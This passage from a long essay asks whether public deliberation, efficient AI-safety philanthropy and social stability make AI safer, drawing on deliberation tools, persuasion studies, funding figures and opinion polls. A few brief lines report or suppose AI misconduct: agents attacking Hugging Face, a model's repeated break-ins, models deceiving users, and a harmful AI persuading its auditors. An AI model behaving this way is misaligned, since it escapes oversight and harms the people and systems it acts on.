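This reply works only if the machine writes statements of that kind. But its developers trained it to win approval, and vague statements are easy to approve. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, when they asked AI agents, each speaking for a simulated person, to draft rules for large groups of AI systems working together. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The agents disagreed when the researchers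 made them divide a fixed budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

Public discussion of AI policy needs to make people weigh trade-offs. Almost everyone can agree that AI should be safe, but people will differ on how many months of delay safety is worth. A legislator therefore learns more from asking how much delay people would accept than from asking whether they want AI to be safe.

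The Habermas Machine also keeps its users apart. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. Private mediation stops a loud member from dominating, but it gives opponents no chance to build trust. Trust probably matters more for getting rivals to keep to a policy than for drafting it.

### Participation, quality and equality

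Fishkin argued that wide participation, careful discussion and equal influence are hard to combine. In an election everyone has an equal vote, but nobody has to think carefully before voting. An online forum is open to all, but organised groups can take it over. A deliberative poll gives participants careful discussion and equal influence, but leaves out nearly everyone else. Consulting people properly can also be slow. Tessler and colleagues describe a public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States, which took 20 years to produce a widely praised rule.

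They suggest that AI mediation could relax these limits. A thousand residents could split into 100 online groups of ten. The AI would find common ground within each group, then among clusters of ten groups, and finally among the clusters. Residents could check the statement at every level, which would be much easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions. Nobody yet knows whether this would work when the stakes are real. The model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English, and participants could exaggerate their views to pull the result towards them.

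Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website meant to remove this burden. Each user's AI agent interviews them, keeps notes on their views and then joins discussions by itself. The agents write and rank candidate statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

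The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity score of 0.745, where the maximum is 1. The average was 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The language models' habits were probably replacing some of what the users thought. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only eight of 91 did.

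Low and colleagues also found a tradeoff between how well statements represented the agents and how specific they were. The site's voting method produced the most representative statements, but two AI judges rated them only about 1.9 out of 5 on average for being specific enough to act on. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.4 but were less representative.

People seem to accept being represented by AI but prefer to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people help divide an AI safety budget using three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent in their place, and giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most participants liked joining the discussion best. Sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between using the single system and taking part directly.

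Equal influence is harder to preserve. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence if their users had told them to write at length or to be less cooperative. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the four other models. If people brought their own agents to a real decision, people who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct it would have more influence.

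### Ranking by agreement across a divide

Polis is a website for large consultations where participants write short statements and vote on each other's. They can agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply, which prevents heated arguments. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that every group supports. Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea to fact-checking. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

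This differs from majority voting. Suppose 80 raters lean one way politically and 20 lean the other. Ninety per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller find note A helpful, or 74 raters in total. Sixty-five per cent of each group find note B helpful, or 65 raters in total. A majority vote would put note A first.

Community Notes instead predicts each rating with the formula

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

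where μ is the average rating, i(rater) is how generous the rater is, and the two f terms describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The last term captures approval that comes from shared politics. What remains in i(note) is approval that politics doesn't explain, and the system ranks notes by it. If the two groups have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the average and the raters' generosity are left at zero, i(note) is 0.50 for note A and 0.65 for note B, so note B comes first. Polis gets a similar result by multiplying the groups' levels of support, which gives 0.09 for note A and 0.42 for note B.

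The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues cites research that found Community Notes effective at identifying poor information. But notes appear only when people on both sides of a divide agree on them, and both sides can share a mistake. An accurate note will also stay hidden if one side rejects it. Polis shows where people agree but doesn't explore their reasons, which is a weakness for policy-making. A legislator could still use it to find AI rules that appeal both to people who fear the technology and to people who are excited by it.

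### What the public has recommended about AI

A few of these exercises have dealt with AI. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reported on a citizens' jury that an Irish patients' organisation convened. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. Its organisers started from 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Three AI companies have also asked the public about the rules for their models.

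| Exercise | Participants | Result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish jury on AI in healthcare, 2024 | 24 | 25 recommendations, including strong regulation and keeping people at the heart of care | No |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40, plus a survey of 734 | 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and human control | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A set of principles, which the company used to train an experimental model | No |
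| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Support for human-like chatbots that remember past conversations, if users know about it | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people worldwide | Views on model behaviour, which the company compared with its own rules | No |

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles from the public through Polis. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing rules. Anthropic later added one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. Meta held a deliberative poll with Stanford University. OpenAI changed some of its rules after its 2025 survey, but the company itself decided which changes to make.

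In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design procedures for public participation. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and concluded that the programme rested on several shared assumptions that participants rarely discussed. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. One good reason to want these is that the companies mostly asked how a chatbot should behave and gave the public no say in whether to train a more powerful one.

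Governments have moved slowly. Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI called for a national citizens' assembly in its first interim report, as one of 85 recommendations (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*). It had to repeat the request in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### AI persuasion

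While these methods spread slowly, AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The researchers compared the change with the effect of an unrelated chat.

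| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI beat the debaters even though they chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight more hours practising against it. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

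The AI's advantage came mostly from writing faster and at greater length. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. This may be a problem for public debate, because few people can check so many claims during a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes. Organisers may be able to reduce the problem by limiting the length of messages.

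In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

But people in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot that people use for everyday tasks can covertly change their political views. They built their own chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive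 conversation on the subject.

The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have changed support by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Even then, 40 per cent never saw it mentioned. If the hidden arguments affected only the users who saw them, the average effect on those users was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So low exposure explains only part of the difference. The chatbot also argued much less each time, because its instructions were to mention basic income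 in passing.

This is reassuring about everyday chatbots, but much less so about using AI in deliberation. Members of a citizens' assembly on AI rules would spend days on a single subject and expect to hear arguments, so a biased AI system that briefed or moderated them could have an effect closer to that of the open conversation. AI companies would also have an interest in the result. Organisers should therefore test the system for bias beforehand and let critics of the industry write part of the briefing. Tessler and colleagues checked the Habermas Machine's statements for bias and found no sign that it was moving opinions.

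Persuasive AI could also affect decisions without involving the public. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with harmful goals might influence the people who audit it. An auditor who spends an hour discussing a worrying test result with the model is having the kind of conversation in which AI is most persuasive.

AI can improve a conversation without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave an AI assistant to one of the two people in an online conversation about a divisive policy. The assistant suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though their opinions on the policy stayed the same.

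### Who has to listen?

Public discussion of AI is limited mainly by its lack of power over decisions. Discussion in small groups is good enough to be useful, and AI may help more people take part. But even forty thousand well-informed citizens couldn't halt a training run if no company or government had promised to act on what they decided.

Ireland's experience with abortion shows that a promise to respond to a citizens' assembly can lead to change. In 2017 an assembly recommended changing the constitution to allow abortion. Parliament took up the recommendation, and the government called a referendum. Two-thirds of voters approved the change in May 2018. The referendum also addressed the assembly's limited reach, because a national campaign put the question to people who had never attended.

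Public input on AI has had no comparable route into law. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI. In an experiment the paper describes, more than 80 per cent of participants felt "more heard" using a new discussion tool than in an ordinary chat room. That is a benefit, but people can feel heard even if no official reads what they wrote.

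The most ambitious proposal is for a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of both companies and governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that the AI race is a "stag hunt" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that everyone would rather cooperate but races for fear that others will. In the earlier example, two companies got 8 each if both waited, and a company that raced alone got 10. If racing alone were worth only 7, each company would wait as long as it trusted the other to do so. Landemore and Tang think that trust requires inspections and a witness all sides believe. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign also calls for global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance.

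A citizens' assembly might strengthen trust between companies that already want to slow down. It would do little if one of them still expected to gain by racing alone, and if it were independent of governments, it would have no law to enforce. Inspectors would also have to do the difficult work of checking what is running in data centres, since citizens can't see that themselves.

A national government could make a smaller commitment by promising, before an assembly meets, to answer every recommendation publicly within three months and to give parliament a vote on any that require a new law. Elected politicians would keep the final decision but would have to defend it. This would help most when a minister privately supports a safety rule but fears that voters won't.

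The question put to the public matters as much as the promise to respond. A company that asks how polite its chatbot should be can follow the public's advice in full without giving up anything important. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation for a standing assembly in Britain. If such an assembly could set its own agenda, it could ask whether a company should release its next model at all, and its members would already be informed when the decision came up.

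## Does more efficient charity make AI safer?

Christiano included more efficient charity in a list of helpful trends he gave Yudkowsky in 2013. Its effects on AI are now easier to trace than those of most other trends on the list. Donors paid for much of the early research on AI safety, and some of the same people and money also helped to start the companies now racing to build advanced AI.

### Why donors paid for AI safety

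Companies mostly pay for research they can profit from, while much safety research also helps their rivals. Suppose a method for detecting deception by AI models would cost $20 million to develop and save ten companies $5 million each. The companies would save $50 million in total, but any company that paid for the method alone would lose $15 million. Governments often fund research of this kind, but few took the dangers of advanced AI seriously before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

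Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a field that began with a small group of private donors. The main funder from 2016 was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2023 it had granted $330 million for work on AI risk. The money paid for research, conferences, fellowships and training programmes, so a student interested in AI safety could find a mentor and a salary.

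### The sums in 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed as much as in all of the previous year.

Companies spend far more on building AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. That is over a thousand times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year, although AI companies also do their own safety research.

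Much larger charitable sums now exist on paper. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has $167 billion in assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Anthropic's stock market debut in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and Pollard (2026) describes the promises that accompanied it in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

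| Source of money | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | AI safety, security and training |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | About $60 million in 2025 | AI safety |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn of Skype | About $35 million in 2025 | Mostly AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion in assets, $41 million granted in 2025 | Disease, jobs, communities and AI risks |
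| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion pledged | Not settled |
| Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, or about $75 billion | Not settled |

The last three rows depend on share prices. When the founders promised in January to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each had about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. By November it was worth more than five times as much, and it could shrink just as fast. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw the pledge. Anthropic's employees may also give generously, and the company will contribute up to three dollars for each dollar they donate, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

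Much of this money will go to other causes. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million in grants to 163 American community groups, including arts organisations and local news outlets (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). Its programme on AI risks is more relevant to AI safety. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* says the programme was finalising more than $130 million in first grants, but these also cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

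The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about 0.02 per cent of its year-end assets, though the comparison is a little unfair because it started the year with only about $14 million. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation in this sense, but if it followed the same rule, it would have to give away about $8 billion a year.

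### What makes charity efficient

Efficiency here means the good that charity does per dollar. It depends on which problem a donor chooses, which grants the donor makes, and how soon the money arrives.

Take a fund that splits $100 million equally among ten projects. The worst project does 1 unit of good per million dollars, the next does 2, and so on up to 10 for the best. The total is

10 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 550 units

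If the fund raises 10 per cent more money and spreads it in the same way, it adds 55 units. If it instead moves the $20 million from the two worst projects to the best one, it loses 30 units and gains 200. The total rises by 170 units, or 31 per cent.

The best project may do less good per dollar with three times as much money. But moving the money to it is still better than raising more if the extra $20 million does at least 4.25 units of good per million, which is less than half the rate of the project's first $10 million.

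It is harder to know which projects are best. If the fund has its ranking upside down, it will take $20 million from the two best projects, give it to the worst, and lose 170 units. If q is the probability that the ranking is the right way up, the expected gain is

170q − 170(1 − q) = 170(2q − 1)

This is more than 55 only if q is above about 66 per cent. A fund whose judgement is only slightly better than chance should therefore spend its time raising money.

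The speed of grantmaking matters more if advanced AI is close. Suppose it is three years away, and a new organisation needs a year to hire people and set up. That leaves two years for useful work, and the organisation would lose a quarter of that time if it had to wait six months for a grant. If advanced AI is 20 years away, it would lose less than 3 per cent.

Coefficient Giving has sped up its grantmaking for this reason. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It is too early to know whether faster decisions have led to worse grants.

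### Can donors tell which research is good?

Donors have much less evidence for comparing AI safety grants than for comparing malaria charities, where they can count nets and estimate deaths prevented. As Campos and Schiff explain, if a catastrophe doesn't happen, it is hard to know whether any particular grant helped prevent it. Even a clear research result can be misleading. If Alice gets a grant to study something that ten other teams are studying, they might have found the same result without her, so the grant may have achieved very little.

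Funders can improve their grants by publishing the reasons for them. If those reasons include a prediction that a team will produce a working test within a year, outsiders can check whether it did. These checks can reveal that a funder is regularly too optimistic about what teams will finish, but not whether the test made anyone safer.

Another method is regranting, in which a funder gives budgets to individuals who know the field and lets them choose projects. Manifund, a website that does this publicly, made 234 grants totalling about $6 million in 2025. It can pay within days, and a regranter may know a promising researcher whom a large foundation would miss. But regranters may favour their friends, and publishing every grant only partly guards against that.

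Donors can also pay for results afterwards. Suppose a donor promises $1 million for a project if it turns out well. An investor who thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of success can invest up to $300,000 now and expect at least to break even. This gives the investor a reason to choose projects carefully. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace tried a small version in 2015, offering to pay for altruistic projects that people had already finished.

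Retroactive payment works badly for projects that could do serious harm. A project might have a 30 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm. On average it does 3 units of net harm, but the investor receives the prize in the good case and loses only the original stake in the bad one. The donor must still judge the results, some of which may not be clear until after advanced AI has arrived.

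There is little direct evidence that any of these methods works for AI safety. A funder could get some by dividing similar applications at random between two methods and asking independent researchers to judge the results several years later. Nobody seems to have done this, and even if a funder did, the judges would disagree about what counts as progress.

AI safety funding currently depends on the judgement of perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide. If they had $1 billion a year to give, each would be responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million. Coefficient Giving says limited staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. A large, sudden increase in donations could therefore make charity less efficient, unless more experienced grantmakers join the field at the same time.

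### What the money has achieved

The best evidence that philanthropy can make AI safer is the organisations it built. Christiano left OpenAI after 2020 to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that later incubated the evaluation group METR. METR helped Anthropic develop its Responsible Scaling Policy, and legislators later built on such frameworks. Anthropic also found its model's fourth break-in while gathering records for METR. Yudkowsky asked for specific stories like this one, in which a non-profit changed what a company and several legislatures knew and did.

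Redwood Research, another non-profit, pioneered research on how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to deceive their users. Its chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The funder's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood and Epoch have good records, as do the people at Resolution, but the size of a grant is not evidence that the research will succeed.

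Donors have probably had their greatest effect by starting work before anyone else would pay for it. A government that wanted to test AI models in 2023 could hire people who had already spent years on the problem. It is harder to say how much of the later legislation would have happened without donors, because ChatGPT alarmed many politicians who had never heard of the organisations donors supported.

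### Charity and the AI race

The networks that funded safety work also helped AI companies. MIRI began in 2000 aiming to speed up advanced AI, and turned to its dangers in 2005. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor.

OpenAI is the most important case because it began as a charity. In 2015, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion for a non-profit laboratory that would build highly capable AI for everyone's benefit. The founders wanted to publish the laboratory's technology and work with competitors.

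OpenAI created a for-profit business in 2019. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*, reports that the non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In 2024 the non-profit gave away $7.6 million and received $4,433 in contributions. An agreement with regulators in October 2025 left its board in charge of the business but made it easier for investors to profit. Musk has sued, claiming that Altman and others betrayed the original mission.

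The fall in spending doesn't prove Musk's claim. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told Beaty that tax forms are poorly suited to showing whether OpenAI is pursuing its charitable mission, and that it matters just as much whether the product serves humanity. On safety, though, the outcome is clearly not what donors would have hoped for, since OpenAI was founded partly to avoid a dangerous race and became one of the leaders in it.

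Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics say that this helped the company succeed and so sped up AI. Moskovitz has replied that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere or slightly earlier, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. The grant ran for three years, at about $10 million a year, or a fifth of what OpenAI spent in 2018. OpenAI had rich backers and could probably have replaced that, but money so easy to replace can't have bought much influence either. The grant probably had less effect, good or bad, than either its critics or its defenders supposed.

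The founding of OpenAI matters more than this grant. DeepMind was already trying to build general AI, so some version of the race would probably have happened anyway, but OpenAI gave DeepMind a serious rival. Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left around the end of 2020 to start Anthropic, which became another rival. The success of ChatGPT two years later drew enormous investment into the field. Some people in AI safety think it is better to have cautious people running leading companies, while others think those people made the race faster, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

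The same uncertainty affects much smaller projects. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that serves the AI safety community, closed one of its core programmes because of serious doubts about whether the programme had done more good than harm. In the ten-project example, even the worst grant did some good. If some grants speed up dangerous AI, a fund gains more from avoiding them than the example suggests.

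OpenAI's non-profit could still do more through its control of the company than through its grants. Christiano joined its board in September 2026 to help oversee safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable.

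### Few donors with a stake in the result

Coefficient Giving probably supplied well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. If its staff wrongly reject an unusual idea, the researcher has few other funders to ask. If each funder had an even chance of rejecting a good idea, half of such ideas would get no money when there was one funder, compared with about 3 per cent when there were five who judged independently. But five funders are also more likely to support a harmful project, since only one has to approve it.

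In practice, the funders are not very independent of one another. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving to lead the OpenAI Foundation's health grants, and Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in 2013, now recommends grants at Coefficient Giving. People who have worked together for years may overlook the same problems.

A large donor's money can also disappear. Many charities were counting on money from the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX when the exchange collapsed in 2022. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that organisations hoping for Anthropic money are still thinking about FTX's collapse. A charity that hires 50 people because of a revocable pledge could have to dismiss them if AI shares fall.

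The new donors have a conflict of interest too, because safety rules could reduce the value of their shares. If a law that delayed new models cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $17 billion, far more than it has ever given away. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the foundation's work on AI risks, wants independent institutions to evaluate AI models. An evaluator funded by the foundation will know that a harsh report on OpenAI could make the foundation poorer, and might soften the report even if the foundation would never punish it. Coefficient Giving has this problem to some degree, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

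Donors could reduce the conflict of interest by selling their shares early, paying evaluators several years in advance and letting an outside panel choose whom to fund. Donors who sell early miss out on any later rise in the share price. Paying in advance costs little, though, and would make it easier for an evaluator to publish bad news about the company that made its donor rich.

### Poverty relief

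Efficient charity often means saving lives or raising incomes in poor countries. In 2014 Christiano doubted that this would improve the very long run. He thought that reducing poverty would speed up progress and help people for the next 200 years, but that the arguments for a lasting benefit were much more speculative than those for work aimed directly at the future.

A commenter replied that poverty relief might have such large effects today that its long-run effects would also be large. That may be true over centuries, but if advanced AI arrives within a few years, a child whom a bed net saves today will still be at school, and probably too young to influence how AI is developed.

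Poverty charity has already affected AI, mainly through the people who evaluated charities rather than the people those charities helped. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that do the most good per dollar. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and Karnofsky later built its AI programme. People who had learned to compare malaria charities began to ask the same questions about AI risk. This supports Christiano's view that better methods can help with problems nobody had in mind, although the same path led to the grant to OpenAI.

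Poverty relief also matters if AI going well includes sharing its benefits widely. Fortune reported that Amodei explained the founders' pledge by warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the new AI fortunes offer a once-in-a-lifetime chance to make an impact on extreme poverty. If the founders gave the whole $112 billion to the roughly 800 million people who live in extreme poverty, each would receive a single payment of about $140. That would help many of them a great deal, but a lasting share in the wealth that AI creates would have to come mainly from jobs, cheaper goods and taxes.

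## Does social stability make AI safer?

In one of Christiano's scenarios from 2013, people run an unsafe AI system to try to avert a social collapse. Social stability is too broad to test as a whole, but researchers measure several parts of it: trust in institutions, political polarisation, economic security and the durability of democratic rule. Each could affect decisions about AI differently.

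Any crisis takes up leaders' time. A minister dealing with bank failures has fewer hours to read a report on AI testing, and may also care less about results that will come after the next election. Suppose a testing law would lose a government 3 units of public support now and gain it 10 in two years. If the minister has an 80 per cent chance of still being in office then, the expected gain is 8 units, which outweighs the loss. If a crisis cuts that chance to 20 per cent, the expected gain is only 2 units, and the minister will probably drop the law even though it would do the public just as much good.

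### Trust in government

Trust affects whether people believe a warning. Suppose the public thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then a government agency warns that it is. If people think the agency would warn about 90 per cent of dangerous systems and 10 per cent of safe ones, they should raise their estimate to 50 per cent. If they think the agency exaggerates, and would warn about 60 per cent of safe systems as well as 90 per cent of dangerous ones, they should raise it only to about 14 per cent. Few legislators would fight for a strict rule against a danger that their voters consider unlikely.

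The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, surveyed trust in 33 member countries, mostly in late 2025. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43 per cent had little or none. Trust fell slightly between 2021 and 2023 but has since been stable, with no sign of a general collapse. The COVID-19 pandemic seems to have raised trust in many countries at first, so a government facing an AI emergency might have a short period in which people would accept unusually strict rules.

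People have less confidence in governments on problems like AI than on physical emergencies. According to the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), 51 per cent expect their government to be ready to protect lives in a large emergency, while 42 per cent expect it to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately and 34 per cent are confident that it balances the interests of present and future generations. The United States did not take part, so the survey did not measure trust in the government with the most power over the leading AI companies. In most countries, the survey used quotas rather than random samples.

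More trust isn't always better. The public relations firm Edelman (2026) surveyed nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries and found the highest trust in China and the United Arab Emirates, which both scored 80 on its index, compared with 47 for the United States and 38 for Japan. Some people in authoritarian countries may hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster. But if the trust is real, it could be dangerous, because a trusted government that wrongly declares an AI system safe will meet less resistance.

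Making institutions deserve trust would be more useful. In the OECD survey, people who thought their government used the best available evidence were 6 percentage points more likely to trust it, after the researchers allowed for other differences between people. This doesn't prove that better use of evidence creates trust, since people who already trust a government may assume it uses evidence well. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) also links trust to having a say in what the government does, which only 31 per cent of people feel they have. If that link is causal, a government's promise to respond to a citizens' assembly on AI could build some of the trust that a later AI rule would need.

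### Polarisation and public opinion

A September poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

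The wording of a poll changes the numbers, but all five surveys compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same question since 2021. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent that year to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026. Three years of rapid progress in AI therefore hardly changed this share, though people may now hold their views more strongly.

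Concern about AI now seems to be dividing along party lines. In October 2025, a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue. Polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in late winter and YouGov (2026) at the start of summer still found little difference between the parties. By September, both the AP-NORC poll and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) showed gaps of more than 20 points between them.

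| Date of poll, 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | AI will have negative effects | 45% | 38% | 7 points |
| May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| Mid-September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| Late September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

Only the second and fourth polls asked nearly the same question, and different pollsters ran them, so some of the change may come from differences in method. But some Republicans may also have changed their views to match President Trump's. AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September, and he opposed one because he feared China would gain an advantage. If Republicans did follow him, an AI law that both parties' voters would have accepted in June may already be harder to pass.

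In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, thinks a party could benefit from convincing the public that it has the right approach. Competition for voters who trust neither party could produce a good law, but it could also produce one that is popular without being good.

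Polarisation could also block a law that most voters want, because each party may refuse to give the other a success. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 49 laws passed by the US Congress in 2025, almost all on minor issues, against 225 executive orders signed by the president. This is not a clear example of deadlock between parties, because the report describes a Republican Congress handing its powers to a Republican president.

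One year in one country can't show how polarisation affects legislation. A convincing study would compare legislatures that became more polarised for some outside reason with similar ones that didn't, and would assess the quality of their laws as well as the number. Polarisation may plausibly prevent good AI laws, but this is unproven without such a comparison. California and New York passed AI safety laws while Congress did not, so deadlock in Washington doesn't rule out all regulation. However, Democrats control both state legislatures, and no state can negotiate a treaty with China.

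Executive orders are a poor substitute for laws on AI safety. A president can issue one in a day, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. A company that expects this has less reason to spend years building the monitoring that an order requires.

### Job losses

Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and that only 27 per cent trust businesses to use it responsibly. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

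It is much less clear how many jobs AI has taken. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, note that economists have not reached a consensus on how AI affects the labour market, and the 2026 findings on young workers are mixed. So far, the political effects come mainly from what people expect AI to do to jobs.

Actual job losses would probably make the subject more urgent. In the OECD survey, 33 per cent of people whose household had lost a job in the past year named unemployment as one of their country's top three problems, compared with 20 per cent of other people. Inflation worried far more people than unemployment did, so AI would have to cause a lot of job losses to become most voters' main concern.

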